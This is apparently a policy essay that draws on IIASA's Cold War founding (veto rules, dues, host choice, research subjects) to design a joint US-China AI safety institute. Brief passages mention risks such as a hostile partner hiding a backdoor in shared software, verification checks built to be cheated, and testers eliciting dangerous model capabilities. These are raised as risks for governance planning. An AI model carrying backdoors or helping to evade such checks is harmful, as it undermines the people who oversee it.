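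In Paris in October 1971, the planners changed the voting rule so that a decision would need both a simple majority of the Council and the support of three-fourths of the founding members. They also agreed to invite Canada and Japan, and two more Soviet bloc countries to offset them. As a result, the institute had twelve founding members in 1972, seven Western and five Eastern.

A three-fourths majority of the twelve founders was nine votes. The West had seven and the East five, so neither bloc could pass a decision alone. Any four founders could block a decision, because only eight votes would remain. The Eastern bloc could therefore lose one ally and still block, and Britain, France, Italy and Canada together could have stopped something that both superpowers wanted. Neither superpower had a veto of its own. To block a proposal, the Soviet Union needed three of its four allies, and the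 United States needed three of its six. Moscow could probably rely on its allies more than Washington could.

The planners counted founders separately because they expected the institute to grow. Raiffa recalled talk of about twenty members. If the three-fourths rule had applied to all twenty, and the eight newcomers had all come from outside the Soviet bloc, the fifteen members outside the bloc could have outvoted the five inside it. Counting only the founders kept the veto based on the 1972 balance, whichever countries joined later. This proved sensible, since of the five countries that joined by 1977, only Hungary belonged to the Soviet bloc.

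| Rule | Votes needed | Eastern votes | Other votes | Votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths of eight members (1970) | 7 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Three-fourths of twelve founders (1971 draft) | 9 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Three-fourths of twenty members (hypothetical) | 15 | 5 | 15 | 6 |

These figures follow the 1971 draft. McDonald counts mutual vetoes among the important features of the 1972 settlement, so the signed charter kept the principle, but its exact terms are less certain. Raiffa remembered majority voting "except on key issues", on which the Soviets had what amounted to a veto, so the higher threshold may have applied only to important decisions. The charter was later revised in 1979, 2008 and 2022, according to the Union of International Associations.

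In practice the Council hardly used the rule. As far as Raiffa knew, its only real vote was on the location, and it made every other decision by talking until someone found wording everybody could sign. He concluded that a charter is a contingency plan for when things go wrong. The years spent on the voting system may not have been wasted, because members who know they can block a decision have less reason to fear discussion, and a majority that knows it will lose a vote has good reason to keep talking.

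### Who paid

The United States and the Soviet Union would each pay a third of the budget, and the other members would divide the last third equally. McDonald gives the planned total as $3 million a year, or $1 million from each superpower and about $167,000 from each of the six other countries then expected. Raiffa, speaking twenty years later, recalled $2 million from each superpower. He may have had a later budget in mind, since the Soviet dues for 1982 were $1.92 million.

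The American team had not expected the Soviets to match the United States' contribution, least of all in convertible currency, which they were always short of. When the planned membership grew from eight to twelve, the newcomers agreed to pay the same as the other smaller members, so Bulgaria owed as much as Japan.

The negotiators had considered basing dues on ability to pay, measured by national income or science budgets. East Germany and Poland would probably have paid less that way, but they too preferred equal shares, which were simple, stable and visibly symmetrical. Status seems to have mattered as well. Raiffa recalled that East Germany insisted on matching West Germany's contribution. East Germany had struggled to be included and had little interest in a discount that would mark it as the lesser of the two Germanys.

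Equal control over the money slowed payments at first. Every cheque Raiffa signed needed a second signature from his Soviet deputy, Alexander Letov. With Raiffa in Massachusetts and Letov in Moscow, a $50 payment could take three weeks. The Ford Foundation solved the problem by giving Raiffa a discretionary fund of $300,000. He spent from it without asking, then told the Council what he had bought and asked it to refill the fund, which it always did.

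Raiffa regretted one financial decision much more, calling it "a terrible error". The founders started small because the United States had said that it would raise its contribution if the experiment worked. By the time the institute had proved itself, the people who had made the promise had lost power, and their successors felt no obligation to keep it.

### The weak national organisations

Under the charter, each National Member Organization was supposed to connect the institute with its own country. The first two directors, Raiffa and Roger Levien, thought a good one would care about the research, have influence with its government and scientists, and have enough money to promote the results at home. Some came close, but McDonald reports that as a group they fell far short.

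He traces the weakness to the negotiations. Bundy, Gvishiani, Zuckerman and Handler had each pressed their country's interests, worked out compromises and promoted the institute at home, but they gave little thought to who would do these jobs after they left. Most member organisations also depended on another body for money, often a finance ministry that cared more about domestic returns than about scientific progress. By 1977 the seventeen members had brought in 34 organisations that felt entitled to a say in how the institute was run.

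The Royal Society, Britain's member, was a distinguished academy but a poor fit for IIASA. It had little interest in interdisciplinary teams working on applied problems, and it regularly complained that IIASA published too little in the specialist journals its fellows read. The newer organisations were often no better suited to the work and had less influence at home. The director and his research leaders ended up spreading the results and raising extra money themselves.

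This weakness would do more damage to an AI safety institute. A study of forest pests can wait a few years for a ministry to notice it, but a test that shows how to get dangerous instructions out of a widely used model has to reach the developer and the regulator quickly. An academy has no authority over either. McDonald advises future founders to build stronger national support from the start. For AI, that would mean choosing member organisations partly for how easily they can reach companies and safety officials.

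### Members for the United States and China

IIASA accepts one member institution from each country. The institution must represent the country's relevant scholarly community, accept the charter and pay its dues, and the Council votes on every application (IIASA, *Governance*). An AI institute could adopt this rule almost unchanged. The National Academy of Sciences, which IIASA listed as its American member in its 2017 annual report, would be an obvious candidate for the United States.

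China has no equivalent private body. The Chinese Academy of Sciences answers to the State Council, the country's cabinet, and the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which funds basic research, is also a state agency. Either would follow government policy. But IIASA never required its members to be independent of the state, only that no government sign its charter. Gvishiani was known to be a senior Soviet official. A Chinese state academy could meet the same condition as the Soviet academy did.

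Because American academies are more independent of their government than Chinese ones, academy membership would protect the institute if the US government withdrew its support, but hardly at all if the Chinese government did. When the Reagan administration stopped paying in the 1980s, another American academy took over the membership and raised money privately. No Chinese academy could keep up a membership that its government had decided to end.

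Companies are a harder case, because they own the frontier models and employ many of the people who understand them. IIASA's rule would exclude them. Suppose an AI institute had twelve national members and also gave votes to five American and five Chinese developers. Under a three-fourths rule, a decision would need 17 of the 22 votes to pass, so six could block it. The five American companies and the American academy would together have six votes, as would their Chinese counterparts. Either country's companies could therefore block a study of their own products with the help of their national academy.

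It would be safer to let companies contribute money and access to models but not vote. IIASA offers a small precedent. From 1979, American corporations gave money to the National Academy of Sciences, which passed it on to IIASA projects of interest to industry. Some of these corporations later helped to maintain the American membership. McDonald thinks future institutes should seek more support from industry and philanthropists than IIASA did. An AI institute that accepted such support would need rules to stop donors from choosing which of their own models the staff examine.

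The mutual veto would also need redesigning, since it relied on the Soviet Union having four dependable allies among the twelve founders. China might have two friendly governments in a group of that size. Those three members could not block anything under a three-fourths rule, because the other nine would have enough votes. Under a four-fifths rule, a decision would need ten votes, so the three could block it. The founders could also require the consent of both the American and the Chinese member for important decisions. That would be clearer, but it would give two members an explicit privilege that IIASA's rule avoided, and the other governments might resent it. In either case, the veto should probably cover the budget, new members and the broad programme, but not individual findings, because a veto over findings would let each country suppress bad news about its own models.

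IIASA's dues formula would suit a small institute. IIASA's planned $3 million would be a little over $20 million in today's money, and a middle-sized country's science ministry could fund an equal share of that without much difficulty. The formula would not work for an institute on the scale of the European "CERN for AI", at €30–35 billion over three years. If two large members paid two-thirds and ten others split the rest equally, each of the ten would owe more than €330 million a year. An institute that size would need a sliding scale, as in the Stanford plan for allied countries. Raiffa's regret about starting small applies to an AI institute of any size. The founders would do well to agree on increases in advance, because the cost of testing the newest models could rise much faster than an academy's budget.

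### Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, so an AI institute would have good reason to want Taiwanese researchers. China considers Taiwan part of its territory and objects when Taiwan takes part in international bodies as a state.

The arrangement that let East Germany into IIASA would only partly help with Taiwan. In 1968 the Soviet Union was asking for East Germany's admission, and the governments that refused to recognise the country were willing to accept its scientists. Taiwan's admission would be opposed by China, one of the two members the institute could not do without. The American side would have to decide whether a seat for Taiwan was worth the risk of losing China, and might well decide it was not.

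An academy in Taipei could perhaps join under a name that does not imply statehood. Taiwan already belongs to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, alongside China, as "Chinese Taipei". To allow this, the founders would have to leave IIASA's phrase "any country" out of the membership rule. China could still veto the application.

Hiring individual scientists would be easier. IIASA's 1972 charter required two-thirds of the research scholars to come from countries with a member organisation, which left up to a third of the posts for people from elsewhere. Under a similar rule, Taiwanese scientists could work at an AI institute without Taiwan belonging to it. They would have no vote, and Taiwan would have no say in how others used their work, but neither side would have to change its position on the island's status.

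### The intergovernmental route

China has meanwhile sponsored a body that governments join directly, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China proposed it on 26 July 2025, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. In its notice of the signing ceremony, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) described WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Its stated purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

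The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The United States was not among them. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July. By November, China's legislature had ratified the agreement and the Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (2026).

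WAICO went from proposal to signature in less than a year, whereas IIASA took six years. WAICO was probably faster mainly because its founders did not have to reach terms with a rival. They did not need to balance an American director against a Chinese chairman, or design a veto that Washington could accept. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to "the call of the Global South". At the same event António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that neither a handful of countries nor a handful of companies could govern AI. China has since said it wants WAICO to focus on practical cooperation and on building up poorer countries' abilities in AI. Those aims may be worthwhile, but they are very different from joint safety research with the United States.

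The legal form would also make American entry difficult. An American government would have to sign an agreement that China drafted and accept a headquarters in a Chinese city. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) describes WAICO as open to "all sovereign states", and most governments do not recognise Taiwan as one, so Taiwan could not join as a recognised state. In 1972 the State Department would not sign a treaty that even implied recognition of East Germany. A body made up of governments cannot avoid that objection the way academies could.

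In October 2023 the United Nations set up an advisory body on AI whose members served in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their employers. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), gave the majority's view without requiring any member to endorse every point. The report recommended an international scientific panel, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The panel has forty experts, no more than two from any one country, who also serve in a personal capacity. They assess published research and report once a year, but they have no laboratory and run no tests of their own.

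Governments created the panel and approved its members, so it was still subject to politics. The United States voted against the appointments in February 2026, but American scientists serve on the panel with Chinese colleagues because experts can serve without their own government's support.

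## Choosing the host country

A neutral host country gives an institute like IIASA a site that scientists from both sides can enter and where neither side controls the police, courts or tax offices. No government has to send its people to live on a rival's territory. But neutrality does not supply good scientists, computers or money, and the negotiators who chose IIASA's site argued about these, and about tax law, at least as much as about neutrality.

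### London, Paris or Vienna

In June 1966 an early American sketch of the institute placed it in Eastern Europe or Austria. A year later the American negotiators preferred London or Paris. Bundy's team had heard in Western capitals that Vienna and other neutral cities lacked the range and concentration of scholars the institute would need. In August 1967 Bundy asked the White House whether it objected to London or Paris, and it did not.

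American academics also seemed unenthusiastic about Vienna. When Bundy's team sent possible recruits a questionnaire in May 1969, they ranked Vienna very low among the locations, but McDonald bases this on only four replies. The National Academy of Sciences later surveyed American scientists and found them split almost evenly between Austria and France. According to Raiffa, however, many of those who preferred France would not go to Austria at all. Some of them, mainly Jewish scientists, worried about anti-Semitism there.

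Neutrality was one of several reasons the Soviets favoured Vienna. The city was also nearby, cheap and cultured, with other international organisations and few strikes. The Austrian government was offering buildings and favourable tax treatment. The Soviets did not insist on a neutral country, as Gvishiani had agreed in Moscow in 1969 to a site in Britain, a NATO member with nuclear weapons. By May 1970 his team was pressing for Vienna, while Britain, France, Italy and West Germany had also made offers.

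Britain dropped out after it expelled about a hundred Soviet diplomats in the early 1970s and relations froze. This episode is the best evidence in the contest that neutrality had practical value. If IIASA had already opened in Britain, its Soviet staff would have been living there during the expulsions. A neutral country can also expel spies, but it has less reason to do so as part of a quarrel between the blocs.

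### Why Laxenburg won

By October 1971 only France and Austria remained. France had offered a former NATO headquarters at Fontainebleau, full of historic rooms and tapestries. When the site committee asked whether the institute could put up blackboards, install computers and set up a library there, the French said everything had to stay as it was. Raiffa, who sat on the committee, still thought the choice between Fontainebleau and Austria's dilapidated palace at Laxenburg was close. Early in 1972 France withdrew Fontainebleau because the estimated cost of renovating it kept rising. It offered to build a new institute in Lyon or Marseille instead, and the committee began to lean towards France. Austria then improved its offer.

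France also tried to get around the treaty that its tax exemption required by proposing that only Poland and Italy sign one, with the other members benefiting from it. The United States accepted this, but West Germany thought that even such a treaty would imply recognition of East Germany. According to Raiffa, France then offered West Germany better terms in ongoing trade talks, and West Germany gave in. By the summer of 1972, Raiffa expected to be running an institute in France and had started to study French.

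The documents McDonald read suggest that Austria was further ahead. By March 1972 Handler and Gvishiani were close to agreeing on Vienna, but kept this quiet to preserve their bargaining power and give France time to compete. That may be why the French still thought they could win. Their ambassador went to the White House two or three days before the vote to ask for a postponement. The site group chose Laxenburg by a divided vote in London on 6 September, according to the minutes McDonald cites, though Raiffa remembered the vote being in October.

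McDonald attributes the choice of Laxenburg to Austrian funding, which made it significantly cheaper than a French site, and to Austria's ability to grant exemptions from taxes and customs duties without a treaty. Neutrality helped put Vienna on the list and maintain Soviet support for it, but was probably not decisive, since a site in France, a NATO member, came close to being chosen. Switzerland, also neutral, had invited the institute too but did not reach the final round.

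The Austrian government kept paying after the vote. It had promised the director an apartment in an old castle on the estate, then discovered that the building was committed to the education ministry. It offered a sports complex with tennis courts, a pool and a sauna instead, but withdrew the offer when Austrian universities asked why they were not getting one. Embarrassed, it paid three years of membership dues from which it had been exempt. The staff moved into most of the palace in 1973, but builders did not finish restoring it until 1976. In the meantime, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already had its headquarters in Vienna, lent the institute rooms and staff.

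### Pugwash without a fixed home

Pugwash never had to choose a permanent meeting site. Of its first ten conferences, held between 1957 and 1962, seven were in NATO countries (three in Canada, two in the United States and two in Britain), two were in Austria and one was in Moscow. Later in the 1960s, Pugwash met in Czechoslovakia, Poland, the Soviet Union and neutral Sweden.

A conference of this kind does not seem to need neutral ground. Having each side host in turn served much the same purpose. A government that distrusted the host risked only a few days of its scientists' time, and if a country obstructed visas, the organisers could meet elsewhere the next year. A research institute cannot move so easily. Its staff have leases and children in local schools, its computers need a building and a power supply, and the institute depends on the host's goodwill for years.

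Governments have rotated their AI summits in a similar way since 2023, holding them in Britain, South Korea, France and India. The next will be in Geneva in June 2027. Scientists who only want to meet could also rotate venues, but a permanent laboratory needs a host that both sides expect to trust for a decade or more.

### The argument over Swiss neutrality

Switzerland is the most obvious candidate, and Fischer and Wenger chose it for their hub in 2019. In Swissinfo's *A 'neutral' hub for artificial intelligence in the Swiss Alps* (early 2023), Fischer called Switzerland a credible host because it is neutral, very globalised, outside the European Union and home to the UN's European headquarters.

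Critics reply that Switzerland is less neutral than it was. It joined the EU's sanctions against Russia in 2022. According to Bloomberg's *Swiss Voters Set to Reject Stricter Neutrality, Early Poll Shows*, this decision led an isolationist group, backed by the right-wing Swiss People's Party, to propose a stricter neutrality rule for the constitution. It would have banned sanctions against states at war unless the UN had adopted them, and restricted cooperation with military alliances. On 27 September 2026, 70.15 per cent of voters rejected the proposal. Ruberry (2026), in *Swiss vote down neutrality measures*, called the result a boost to NATO's efforts to counter Moscow.

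A factsheet by Volt Switzerland, a political party, gives arguments for and against strict neutrality. A strict rule is predictable and treats all parties alike, and an older school of thought on mediation holds that a third country is acceptable as a host because it is impartial. Volt also notes that Swiss neutrality has shifted between stricter and looser forms.

For an AI institute, the worry would be that sanctions could cut off its Chinese members in a crisis. If China blockaded Taiwan and the EU imposed sanctions, Switzerland might adopt them too. The Chinese academy might then be unable to pay its dues through a Swiss bank, and researchers from a sanctioned university might lose their posts.

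The Swiss government replies that sanctions are compatible with neutrality. The Swiss foreign ministry's guide *Neutrality* (2026) traces the law of neutrality to the Hague Conventions of 1907. A neutral state may not join a war between other states, give either side military support or let them use its territory. If it restricts private exports of military equipment, it must treat both sides equally. Simon Plüss, who heads the government's work on sanctions and export controls, said in a statement published by the government that sanctions let Switzerland respond to serious breaches of international law while preserving its neutrality. Foreign minister Ignazio Cassis said the September vote was not a vote against neutrality and that Switzerland would remain neutral.

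The reply is legally convincing, but it offers an AI institute little protection. The law of neutrality covers wars between states, and the United States and China are at peace. Even the rejected proposal would have done little for the institute in peacetime, because it banned sanctions only against states at war. *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported the result without criticism. The report contains no sign that Beijing has stopped seeing Switzerland as neutral, though it is not a statement of policy.

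Some Swiss supporters of a larger role for their country in AI consider the credibility of institutions such as its central bank and financial regulator a deeper asset than neutrality. This view appears in *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026), a report by the Swiss organisations GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace, which drew on a round table and 52 substantive written submissions gathered before the Geneva summit. Many other contributors named neutrality as a strength. Those who emphasised institutions were describing their own country, but the history of Laxenburg supports them, since Austria won largely on terms it could put in writing. A host agreement for an AI institute could go further than Austria's by promising that staff could stay, and dues could still be paid, if the host later joined sanctions against a member's country.

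### Switzerland, Austria and Singapore compared

None of the three likely hosts stays out of every dispute. Austria has been neutral under its constitution since 1955, but it joined the EU in 1995 and applies EU sanctions. Switzerland can decide case by case whether to adopt them. Singapore has no treaty of neutrality. It lets American warships and aircraft use its bases, trades heavily with China, and imposed its own sanctions on Russia in 2022. Its main advantage over the other two is that it is outside Europe and not involved in the EU's disputes with China. But it is much closer to Taiwan, and a war there would put Singapore under strong pressure from both sides.

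The tax problem that hurt France's bid in 1972 would be easier to solve now. Austria has already solved it for IIASA. Swiss law lets the government grant tax and other privileges to some international bodies that have no member governments. Gavi, a vaccine fund in Geneva that is legally a private foundation, has these privileges. Singapore hosts the secretariat of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum.

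Getting researchers into the host country could be harder than getting the institute a tax exemption. Switzerland limits the number of work permits for people from outside Europe, though recognised international organisations can usually bring in staff under separate rules. In June 2026, 54.8 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a plan to cap the population at 10 million, which would have required limits on immigration (Lavanchy, 2026, *Analysis of the Swiss vote against capping the population at 10 million*). Chinese AI researchers face a more specific obstacle because ETH Zurich, the country's leading technical university, screens applicants from China and some other countries under export control and sanctions rules. An institute that relied on ETH for laboratories or joint posts might have to accept the same screening. Singapore admits both Chinese and American citizens without a visa for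 short visits, which suits conferences, but long-term staff need work passes. Austria would have to arrange visas and residence permits for citizens of both countries.

Of the three countries, Switzerland has the best computing for public research. Its Alps supercomputer is among the most powerful in Europe, and researchers used it to train Apertus, an open language model, according to the FDFA's *How Switzerland became a global hub for artificial intelligence* (2026). But respondents to the Swiss consultation warned that the country lacks production-grade computing certified for private or regulated work. That gap would matter if a company lent the institute a closed model, because the company would want strong guarantees about the machines holding it. Austria could apply for time on the EU's shared supercomputers, whose owners set their own conditions. Singapore is short of land and power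 for data centres, and largely stopped approving new ones between 2019 and 2022.

All three countries depend on advanced chips that American export rules cover. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on how many of these chips most countries could buy. It exempted eighteen close allies, but not Switzerland, Austria or Singapore. The Trump administration dropped the plan that May, but the list shows that a neutral host can rank below an ally when Washington decides who gets chips. American officials have also worried that traders in Singapore pass restricted chips on to China. An institute with Chinese staff would attract the same suspicion in any of the three countries, and the host's neutrality would not exempt the institute from American law.

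On balance, Switzerland looks best equipped for a laboratory. Austria has more experience of running one for rival countries, and Singapore may suit meetings better than a large computing centre.

### What the Swiss are offering

The closest thing to a current offer comes from Switzerland, but it is to host a summit rather than an institute. UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a collection of papers by the Swiss communications and foreign ministries, presents the country as a bridge-builder between competing powers. It also expresses concern about Geneva's position. UN headquarters wants to move digital policy to New York, Gulf and European cities are trying to attract international organisations, and American policy is shrinking the organisations already in Geneva.

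Swiss ministries planned to spend about 5 million francs on an AI summit, compared with about 43 million for the British summit of 2023. They proposed inviting ministers rather than heads of government, whose security would cost several million more. The cabinet refused to provide more money from the general federal budget, and the ministries warned in June 2025 that Switzerland could not hold the summit unless they closed a gap of about 2 million francs. They later secured pledges of 2.5 million from cantons, companies, foundations, universities and others. Austria, by contrast, restored a palace for IIASA. The Swiss government might find more money for a permanent institute than for an event, but it has not yet shown that it would.

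Fabiola Gianotti, who led CERN from 2016 to 2025, will help shape the summit and encourage initiatives that could come out of it, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, from the federal communications office (OFCOM). Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament, wants these initiatives to include permanent institutions. In *Parldigi direkt*, Andrey (2026) proposed turning Switzerland's national cybersecurity testing institute into an independent tester of AI models, making Geneva the place where countries negotiate rules for the most dangerous systems, and contributing the Alps supercomputer and the Apertus language model to a decentralised "CERN for AI". He reports that members of every parliamentary group have put forward a motion asking for this level of ambition and the money to support it, and that the government recommends accepting the motion.

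The government has been more cautious about a treaty. In November 2026 it opposed a motion to use the summit to start work on a binding agreement on severe AI risks, though it partly shared the aim, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). A testing institute would need less diplomacy, but Andrey proposes a Swiss body whose findings other countries would trust, not one run jointly by Chinese and American scientists.

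Some Swiss projects use "neutral" in a different sense. Lab42, a small laboratory that opened in Davos in 2022, promoted "politically neutral" AI as a counterweight to China and the United States. The town's mayor wanted a third centre of AI research, independent of companies and states. Such a centre would compete with the two powers, whereas IIASA's host gave the Cold War rivals a place to work together and left the research to them.

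## Choosing subjects that rivals can share

The founders of IIASA agreed early in their talks to keep military and strategic subjects out of its programme, a decision McDonald considers essential to their success. Civilian subjects such as population and the oceans still caused trouble, and Howard Raiffa, the first director, needed other ways to keep the work politically safe. An AI safety institute could not adopt the founders' rule without giving up much of its purpose, because a ban on every subject of military interest would prevent it from studying whether models help people build weapons or break into computer networks.

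### How IIASA avoided political trouble

Raiffa toured the members' capitals and collected their suggestions for projects. No suggestion had every member's support, so he put together a programme with something for each of them. Everyone agreed that a small institute should have only three or four projects, but Raiffa recalled that they compromised on seven or eight, some of which later received "benign neglect". He came to see an advantage in the excess, writing in *Long-Range Policy Options for IIASA* (1974) that it had let scientists start work without first fighting over which subjects to leave out.

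The applied projects dealt with long-range problems. Governments seemed less likely to interfere with a study of energy supply decades ahead than with one of this year's oil contracts. Raiffa also set up a methods group, so if a government did interfere, the staff could turn to work on methods for a while. The group studied how to choose between options when several goals conflict, and game theory, the mathematics of decisions among parties with different interests. It also used its techniques to help the applied projects, for example by working out with the ecologists how best to manage forests.

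The methods group was also the Soviet half of a compromise over what the institute should study. In October 1968 Jermen Gvishiani, the chief Soviet negotiator, urged his Western counterparts to concentrate on methods, because the institute would face fewer crises the less it had to do with politics. According to Brooks and McDonald (1997), Soviet leaders also hoped that new methods and a big enough computer would finally make their planned economy work, but they did not want applied studies that might let foreigners examine its record too closely. The British negotiator, Solly Zuckerman, wanted only applied research, and Western scientists in general thought the institute would be pointless without it. The two sides repeatedly announced that they agreed, then found that they did not. In the end each accepted the other's preference in exchange for its own. Eastern European members also wanted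 the institute to act as a consultant on their particular problems, and Raiffa allowed this when the work included research that advanced the field.

Population was harder to include. The Americans insisted on a project about it. Gvishiani thought it was a terrific subject but expected trouble at home, where officials regarded overpopulation as a capitalist problem, so the institute didn't start one. Three years later, Soviet reviewers complained that the programme was unbalanced because it had nothing on population. Raiffa and Gvishiani laughed, started a project on food and agriculture, and included population in it.

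Global modelling divided IIASA's Western members. It used computers to simulate the world's population, resources and economy together, as in *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book that made the Club of Rome famous. Aurelio Peccei, the club's president, had helped to found IIASA and wanted it to do this work. Zuckerman disliked it so much that he threatened to withdraw the Royal Society. Under the eventual compromise, IIASA built no global models of its own but held conferences where modellers presented theirs. This pleased the modellers because it gave them an audience, and the critics because every model had to be documented and open to sceptical questions.

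In 1974 the Council rejected a proposal from Raiffa as too political, even though it was for a summer exercise and not a full project. Governments were then negotiating a treaty on the law of the sea, and Raiffa suggested that interested groups come to Laxenburg, where IIASA scientists could build models for them. One model might have covered the economics of mining manganese nodules, lumps of metal ore on the deep sea floor. Twenty years later the Council readily backed research on international negotiations about population and global warming.

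In his 1974 paper, Raiffa listed arms control, the law of the sea and trade as critical problems that IIASA might not be able to include in its formal research. He suggested inviting senior scientific advisers from several countries to discuss one such problem at Laxenburg for a few weeks or months. They would write no papers and keep no official minutes, and their governments would pay a fee to cover the costs.

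### Why AI safety is closer to the rivalry

Pollution and energy mattered to both blocs, but neither expected research such as river modeling to decide the Cold War. The United States and China expect AI to affect their military and economic strength, and the most important safety tests measure abilities that armies and intelligence agencies also want. The founders of Pugwash faced a similar problem and chose to discuss weapons directly, but they only had to talk, whereas an AI safety institute would have to run these tests.

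Some safety research also makes AI more capable. This dual-use problem is clearest in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answer those people prefer. The method makes a model less likely to insult its users or help them commit crimes. It also makes the model much better at following instructions, which makes it more useful for almost any purpose, including military ones.

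Testing can have the same double effect. To find out whether a model could help an attacker, testers have to get the best performance they can from it, and the techniques they discover will work for other people too. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. Testers use the technique, and developers have since built the instruction into some of their products. A precise test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a way to measure progress.

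Focusing on methods, as Raiffa did at IIASA, would give an AI institute less protection from political conflict. At IIASA, methods were politically neutral, but applications were awkward because they could expose how Soviet planning really worked. In AI, companies and countries compete over methods. A new general technique for making models obey orders, for example, would interest both the American and Chinese militaries. Some applications are fairly harmless. A joint study of how accurately chatbots answer medical questions in Hindi and Swahili would probably alarm nobody in Washington or Beijing.

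Still, rivals have shared safety technology before without sharing the weapon itself. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Each side gained if the other had fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. The difficulty for an AI institute is finding safety research that is as easy to separate from the technology it protects.

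### Four risks and four areas of research

Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and twenty co-authors addressed this problem in April 2025, in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They began from the fact that rivals already cooperate. American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors for American work on AI safety. However, most American safety papers have no foreign authors.

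The paper describes four risks that a government might see in joint safety research:

- The work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is an example.
- It could help the rival more than it helps one's own side. This mainly worries whichever country is ahead.
- It could expose secrets that have nothing to do with how AI works. A study of how AI might attack a country's digital networks may require a detailed account of those networks.
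- It could give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software or misusing shared computers.

Bucknall and colleagues then examined these risks in four areas where countries had begun to cooperate or prominent people had urged them to. The first is verification, which means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. The second is protocols, which are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. The third is infrastructure, which covers shared software and computers for safety research. The fourth is evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves.

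| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

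"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" concludes that verification and protocols are easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations, though it does not advise rivals to avoid the last two.

Verification did well because it mostly confirms what a country has already declared. The paper compares it to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory with certified cameras of an agreed resolution. The risks come from the process, since an inspector who counts chips in a data centre may also learn how its security works, and a partner who helps design the checks could build in a way to cheat them. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders who find flaws.

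Protocols received the lowest risk ratings because they record existing knowledge, so nobody has to hand over a model or a secret. The main danger is political, since governments and companies have long used standard-setting to favour their own industries.

Shared infrastructure can be misused. A computing cluster built for safety experiments can also train a harmful model, and a partner could tamper with it. But if a country used a shared cluster to seek a decisive advantage, its partners could notice.

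Evaluations vary in how much they would reveal to a rival. A joint test of whether a model gives biased or false answers would reveal little. Testing whether a model can help with biological or nuclear weapons requires specialist knowledge that governments guard closely, and the techniques for drawing out a model's best performance are valuable in themselves.

The ranking is a useful guide to risk, but an institute should not choose its programme from it alone, because Bucknall and colleagues did not try to measure the benefits. Protocols are safe largely because they contain little that is new, which also leaves researchers little to discover. The paper also did not rate research on training models to be safer, where the overlap with capability is probably greatest. This omission may partly explain why no area received a rating above moderate.

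### What scientists agreed in Singapore

More than a hundred people from eleven countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 to decide what AI safety research the world needs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) came out of that meeting. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and researchers from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Others worked for government safety institutes in Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. All took part as individuals, without committing their employers.

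A planning committee of eight, two of them from Tsinghua, prepared a draft. They drew on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by 33 governments, and on research agendas from companies, academics and public bodies. They sent the draft to all participants and revised it several times after written comments and in-person discussion. The final text sorts research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems once they are in use. It leaves out policy research.

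The second meeting took place on 18–19 May 2026, with more than a hundred participants from thirteen countries. The committee had grown to fourteen members, five of them from Chinese institutions. In 2025 the Chinese participants had come mostly from universities and research laboratories, but the contributors now included staff from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. This change was important because the companies build many of the models that the research is about. The contributors also included two people from a think tank under China's industry ministry. No American federal agency appears on either year's list of contributors. The Americans came mostly from companies, universities and non-profit groups, though one official from New York City's government took part in 2025.

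In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) added a fourth area, societal resilience, because incidents had increased quickly. It means preparing society for failures and misuse that are not prevented. They also reported that the best open-weight models were three to twelve months behind the best closed ones, and that developers could not protect open-weight models with the usual safeguards.

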